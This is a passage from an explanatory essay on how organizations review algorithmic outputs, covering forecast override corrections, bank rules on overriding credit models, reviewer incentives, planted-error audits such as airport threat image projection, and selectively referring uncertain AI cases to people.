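| Retailer, upward | 26.1% | 41.8% | 31.1% | 21.1% |
| Retailer, downward | 28.0% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 11.8% |

A formula with fitted weights halved the error in the retailer's increases, but it was probably also removing stock that the retailer's staff wanted, because they had often added a safety margin on purpose. The formula did little for the manufacturers' decreases, because staff there already gave bad news almost the right weight.

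In the table, halving those decreases looks useful, but the improvement came from only one of the three companies. The average error also rose from 29.8% to 49.3%. The 49.3% is suspiciously high, because the error of a forecast halfway between two others can't exceed the average of their errors, which here is 41.2%. The researchers may have excluded different extreme cases for each method. Even so, halving plausibly did harm, since many of the decreases were already too small.

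A formula for blending estimates also gives a confirmed order the same weight as a hunch, as people tend to do when they blend estimates in their heads. An organization that wants to use the rare, decisive facts that staff know and the algorithm misses therefore needs to allow some exceptions, and staff will have a reason to claim them.

Staff can also defeat a correction formula by exaggerating their changes. If the system forecasts 600 units and the company halves every change, a manager who wants 700 will enter 800. Fildes and colleagues warn that forecasters may distort their numbers like this, or put less effort into them because a formula will correct them anyway. Either response would make weights based on past data unreliable. Goodwin (2002), in *Integrating management judgment and statistical methods to improve short-term forecasts*, acknowledges the power of such formulas but recommends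 that researchers concentrate on software that helps people combine judgment and statistical forecasts voluntarily.

### Bank rules on overriding credit models

Banks have had formal rules on overrides for longer than most organizations. The Basel framework, a set of international standards that national regulators put into law, lets some banks use their own credit ratings to calculate how much capital they need. These banks must document their rating systems and have them independently reviewed. They must also monitor cases in which staff override a model's rating, leave out variables or alter inputs. They must name the people who may approve overrides and separately track how the overridden ratings perform.

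Tracking works better for some overrides than for others. If staff approve a loan that the model would have refused, the bank can later see whether the customer repaid it. If they refuse a loan that the model would have approved, the bank cannot learn whether the customer would have repaid it, just as a court that detains a defendant cannot learn what the defendant would have done if released.

American regulators issued broader guidance on models in 2011, asking banks to document their models, monitor their performance and subject them to "effective challenge", meaning critical review by informed, objective people with enough influence to get faults fixed. Banks were also supposed to analyze the reasons for overrides and the results. The regulators treated a high override rate as a possible sign that the model needed work, which is more sensible than treating it as proof of good oversight.

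The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other federal regulators, replaced that text on April 17, 2026. The OCC regulates national banks, and its version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring models. RegAlert's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) summarizes the new text as covering monitoring, independent challenge and documentation throughout a model's life.

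The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore applies to a conventional credit score but not to a language model that drafts a loan assessment.

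Berg and colleagues studied loan officers who changed customers' figures instead of overriding the rating. Counting overrides would not have revealed these changes, which is why the Basel rule on altered inputs matters.

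## Changing what reviewers are rewarded and blamed for

Rules on changing outputs don't remove the motive for changing them, as the European bank found when its loan officers altered customers' figures instead of overriding ratings. If a rule blocks one way of lowering a forecast, a sales manager still has as much to gain from a low one, and someone who knows the business well can often find another way.

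Rules also depend on managers to enforce them, and the bank rarely looked at its record of the repeated entries. An organization can instead try to change what reviewers gain or lose by interfering with an output.

### Paying for correct decisions

An employer who rewards reviewers only for the errors they catch encourages needless overrides. Suppose a case has two possible decisions and the algorithm has a probability *p* of being wrong. Let C be the credit for a correct override and A the credit for correctly leaving the output alone. A reviewer who wants as much credit as possible will override when

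*p* > A ÷ (A + C)

If only overrides earn credit, A is 0, and reviewers gain by overriding any output that might be wrong. Giving acceptances and overrides equal credit raises the threshold to 50%, which is also the right threshold for being correct as often as possible.

With numerical forecasts, a company can publish the value added by each stage of review. In this invented example, each percentage compares a stage's average error with the error of the stage before it:

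| Stage | Average error | Value added by this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Software's forecast | 100 units | |
| Logistics baseline | 98 units | +2% |
| Review meeting | 85 units | +13% |
| Senior management's changes | 95 units | −12% |

A single figure for the whole process would be +5%, which looks respectable but doesn't show that senior managers undid much of the meeting's work. The drug company could not have made such a table because it never saved the software's forecasts. A company should also measure errors against what customers ordered rather than what it sold, so that filtering isn't mistaken for accuracy.

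Paying people for accuracy does not eliminate honest misjudgment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, had people judge whether statements were true after seeing an AI system's estimate. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, had a better chance of winning $20 if their probability estimates were accurate, and saw the right answer after every statement. They also had no departmental interests to protect. Yet when the AI was fairly confident, they would have done better by copying it. The researchers found that participants fell short mainly because they trusted their own information too much, not because they trusted the AI too little.

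It is also hard to use scores based on results to tell good reviewers from idle ones when the algorithm is good, because both are nearly always right. In many jobs, nobody ever learns the right answer, so even the small difference in their accuracy couldn't be measured.

### Planting known errors

An organization can avoid both problems by inserting some errors of its own. Airports do this with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener examines the bag again without the added image.

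In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million of these planted images, which 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items in 1,184 covert tests. Screeners who found more of the planted images were more likely to find the real items. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test.

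A screener needs to see many planted images before the score means much. Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that reflects real differences between them, and the rest is chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 if the score has consequences for the screener, and this took 214 images on average. If a test of a certain length has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has a reliability of

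*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

This is a serious obstacle for smaller offices. Suppose a benefits official reviews 500 cases a year and 3% of them contain planted errors. That is 15 planted errors a year, so the official would need almost seven years to reach 100. If the airport's figures carried over, a year's score would have a reliability of only about 0.26. The office could still use the results to judge a whole team, but it should not discipline anyone over them. Anthropic's test of permission prompts had a similar limit. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the test could measure the group but not rank individuals.

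Planted errors also have to be realistic. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) warns that artificial-looking images may undermine the method. Screeners at the European airport found planted items more often than real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would stop 90% of real weapons. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognize images they had seen before.

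#### When errors are rare

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which affects how people search. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites an experiment with simulated baggage in which people's miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people looking for rare targets examine fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that no target is there. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people better at finding rare targets, but how common a target was had a stronger effect than how much it was worth.

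Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets could replace the second reader in breast screening. In Victoria, Australia, two radiologists read each scan and a third settles disagreements. The researchers imitated this with young adults searching for faint shapes on a screen, where 4% of the images contained a target. In the alternative procedure, only one person searched each image, and the time saved was spent on extra images that all contained a target, which raised the share with targets to 44%. Participants knew about the planted targets and got feedback on them.

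In the more realistic of the two experiments, people using the alternative procedure found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. They seemed to have become more willing to say "yes" without getting clearly better at telling targets from harmless shapes, so Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. But Chen and Howe also cite studies in which professional baggage screeners and cervical cancer screeners got better at telling targets from non-targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. The benefit may depend on the task and on who is doing it.

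A few more false alarms may be acceptable at an airport, where most lead only to a bag search. They do more damage when they cause reviewers to replace correct decisions with wrong ones. Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 200 wrong. Before the office starts planting errors, its reviewers catch 60% of the real errors and override 1% of the correct decisions, which leaves 178 wrong decisions. Afterwards, they catch 80% of the real errors but override 3% of the correct decisions, which leaves 334. The reviewers' detection score has improved, but claimants now receive more wrong decisions than the 200 the software would have made alone.

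An office should therefore also check how often reviewers change outputs that it knows to be correct. The European airport could not measure how often its screeners raised false alarms, because its system did not separate these from bags that screeners rejected for other reasons, such as too much liquid. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their planted-image scores, and a screener whose pay depends only on finding threats has a reason to flag too many bags.

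If used carefully, planted errors could make reviewers less inclined to make changes for show, because catching 45 of 50 planted errors is better proof that a reviewer is needed than rewording 50 correct reports. This is an inference, since the airport study did not examine motives. Someone with no stake in the score should plant the errors. An AI laboratory, for example, could give the job to its outside assessors.

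### Letting a neutral group run the process

Department heads have more to gain from a particular forecast than most reviewers do, and a company can't easily pay them all for the same thing, because sales staff have to sell and finance staff have to watch costs. *Managing Functional Biases in Organizational Forecasts* (Oliva and Watson, 2009) examines how a consumer electronics company dealt with this. According to INSEAD Knowledge, which calls the company Leitax, the company's sales, operations and finance departments each produced their own forecast.

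Oliva and Watson distinguish intentional bias, which came from conflicting incentives and the distribution of power in the company, from unintentional bias, which came from blind spots in people's information and procedures. The company's new process had departments exchange information and state the assumptions behind their forecasts. INSEAD Knowledge uses the case to illustrate a "common folder" of information that everyone consults before making a forecast. If sales predicts 700 units and finance predicts 600 from the same folder, they cannot blame the gap on different facts and have to discuss their assumptions.

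The company also created an independent group to manage the forecasting process. The group did not produce the forecasts itself, so the departments could still contribute what they knew, but none of them controlled how the company settled on a number. Oliva and Watson conclude that this reduced the politics enough for the company to improve its forecasting. They also warn that such a system creates biases of its own. For instance, a group that runs the process might come to care more about reaching agreement than about getting the number right.

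*Cross-functional alignment in supply chain planning* (Oliva and Watson, 2011) suggests that rules can work even when people's motives stay the same. The departments in the study managed to plan together although their formal incentives did not support it, which the paper credits to both the planning process and social factors. It also suggests that departments can keep different incentives, which help each one stay focused on the people it serves.

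A loan officer acting alone could enter a false income, whereas a sales manager who wanted a low number had to defend the assumptions behind it to colleagues who wanted a high one. A process that makes people with opposing interests check one another may therefore work even if pay does not change, but case studies like these cannot show how often it does.

### Recording the prediction, the target and the decision

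A neutral process is of limited use if the same number has to serve as a prediction, a target and a decision. A prediction is what the company expects to happen, a target is what it wants staff to achieve, and a decision is what it will do, such as how many units to make. Suppose the company predicts sales of 600, sets the sales team a target of 660 and makes 640 units to be safe. If it then sells 610, the prediction was off by 10, the team missed its target by 50, and 30 units are left over. Each figure is useful to a different manager. If the company had recorded only 660 and called it the forecast, it would see an error of 50 and might blame the software or the forecaster.

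The textbook chapter *Sales and operations planning* describes a monthly process that keeps these steps in order. Departments share information and agree on a forecast, the sales department uses it to develop targets, and the operations department then plans stock and production. Each number can have a named owner, and a manager who wants a more ambitious target can set one without changing the forecast.

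Separate records make manipulation easier to see, but they don't remove the reason for it. If the sales target is always 10% above the forecast, a sales team that talks the forecast down from 600 to 550 lowers its target from 660 to 605. FM magazine's *How algorithms and human conversations can remove forecasts’ bias perception* notes that managers who are ahead of target early in the year may also hide it, to keep their resources or have a buffer if things go wrong later. A company could weaken both temptations by basing targets on something the team can't influence, such as growth in the whole market.

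### Hiding who followed the algorithm

In Weitzner's model, unskilled workers override the algorithm only because the manager can see its forecast. A company could therefore hide the algorithm's outputs from the people who decide on pay and promotion, while still showing them each reviewer's final answers and results.

The theories of reputation and blame predict opposite effects. Overrides should fall if reviewers had been overriding to look skilled, but rise if they had been following the algorithm because an override could get them into trouble, as some call workers in Allegheny County did. An office that tried this would therefore learn something about its reviewers' motives as well as the design.

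Almog's experiment tests the first prediction fairly directly. Freelancers whose reliance on the AI was hidden from the evaluator used it more and were more accurate. But they were labelling pictures, and their mistakes could not hurt anyone, so we can learn little about blame from the experiment.

Hiding the algorithm's outputs also makes it harder to catch a reviewer who approves everything, and British regulators expect organizations to record how a human was involved. A separate audit team could see the full records but report only on whole offices. But after a serious accident, investigators would look up what the algorithm had recommended. Reviewers who know this will probably still worry about blame when the stakes are highest.

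### Protecting careful reviewers from blame

An organization could instead promise not to punish reviewers for following or overriding the algorithm if they documented a careful review. The promise should have little effect on reviewers who override to look skilled, because managers would still see the overrides and draw conclusions from them. Its effect on reviewers who fear blame depends on the details of the promise.

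The blame threshold depends on the ratio between the blame for a wrong override and the blame for wrongly following the algorithm, so reducing both by the same proportion would make reviewers less anxious without changing their decisions. The organization has to make the two kinds of blame equal, for example by capping both at the same low level.

Reducing blame can make reviewers less willing to override the algorithm if overrides still require paperwork. Suppose either mistake brings one unit of blame and explaining an override adds half a unit of trouble. The reviewer will then override only when more than 75% sure that the algorithm is wrong. If the organization halves the blame for both mistakes but keeps the paperwork, that threshold rises to (0.5 + 0.5)/1, or 100%, and the reviewer will never override. The organization should therefore require the same documentation when reviewers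 agree with the algorithm, at least in a random sample of cases.

The radiology experiments suggest that visible care may reduce blame, since participants were more forgiving of a radiologist who had looked at the scan twice. The experiments did not test whether legal protection would change radiologists' decisions. The Danish family doctors rarely face personal sanctions for mistakes but still gave an AI result much less weight than an equally accurate urine test, so legal protection alone is unlikely to make people use AI well.

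### Sending people fewer cases

In every design so far, a person reviews each output. Agarwal and colleagues developed a method for deciding which cases need human review, and tested it on the true-or-false statements drawn from a Wikipedia-based database.

The method relies on one curve. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, adjusted so that about 70% of the statements with an *x* of 70% really are true. Let V(*x*) be the share of statements that people judge correctly after seeing *x*. The AI alone would be right with probability *x* if it answered "true" and 1 − *x* if it answered "false". The organization should therefore send a case to a person only if

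V(*x*) > the larger of *x* and 1 − *x*

The researchers estimated the curve from 1,501 American participants, who judged 30 statements each and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without web access. When it gave a statement a 57% chance of being true, people were right about 64% of the time, so their review improved accuracy. At 81%, people were right about 79% of the time and made the result slightly worse. The best rule was to send people the statements the AI rated between 33% and 69% and automate the rest.

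A second experiment, with new participants, compared this rule with the alternatives:

| Who decides | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Having people review every case was less accurate than using the AI alone, and dividing the cases between people and the AI was more accurate than either. Showing people the AI's probability for the uncertain cases made no clear difference. Dividing the cases also cut the average time people spent per statement by 55%, from about 45 seconds to 20.

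The advantage of involving people shrinks as AI improves. The researchers calculated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web access, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. Sending 13.9% of the statements to people would raise accuracy only to 86.7%, and having people decide every statement with Sol's help would lower it to 83.0%.

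Selective referral could also weaken some of the motives for needless changes. Sol was wrong on about one statement in seven overall, but it would be wrong on at least 31% of the statements it would refer to people. Reviewers who find a real error in about a third of cases don't have to invent changes to look useful, and errors this common are harder to overlook. The experiment did not test this, because its participants had no jobs or departments to protect and the statements were politically neutral.

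#### What an organization might lose

The main objection is that outside information may be most valuable when the algorithm is confident. Meehl's equation gave its prediction about the professor a 90% probability, so under this rule nobody would have asked the doctor about the broken leg.

Agarwal and colleagues' own data partly answer this. They calculated that using a statistical formula to combine the AI's probability with people's opinions on every statement would give 75.3% accuracy, barely above the 74.9% from dividing the cases. In this task, not asking people about the confident cases therefore reduced accuracy very little. If staff in another job often knew decisive facts about such cases, the curve for that job would show it, and the method would send them more of those cases.

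But the curve is an average, and a few broken-leg cases would hardly change it. An organization that automates its confident cases should therefore let staff and the people affected report new facts, and send any case with such a report to a reviewer. It should also have people check a random sample of the automated cases. Otherwise it will not notice if the AI's confidence stops being justified.

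The objection is also about accountability. Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may prefer humans to make final decisions in some settings. Defenders of selective referral can reply that an official who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day provides little accountability, and that one with fewer cases has time to listen. This is a good reply for people who appeal, but many of those who most need help don't know how to appeal.

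A benefits office could address much of this concern by automating only high-confidence approvals and sending every proposed refusal to a person. Reviewers would then spend part of their time on refusals that were nearly all correct, so the office would still need to plant errors to check whether reviewers were reading them.
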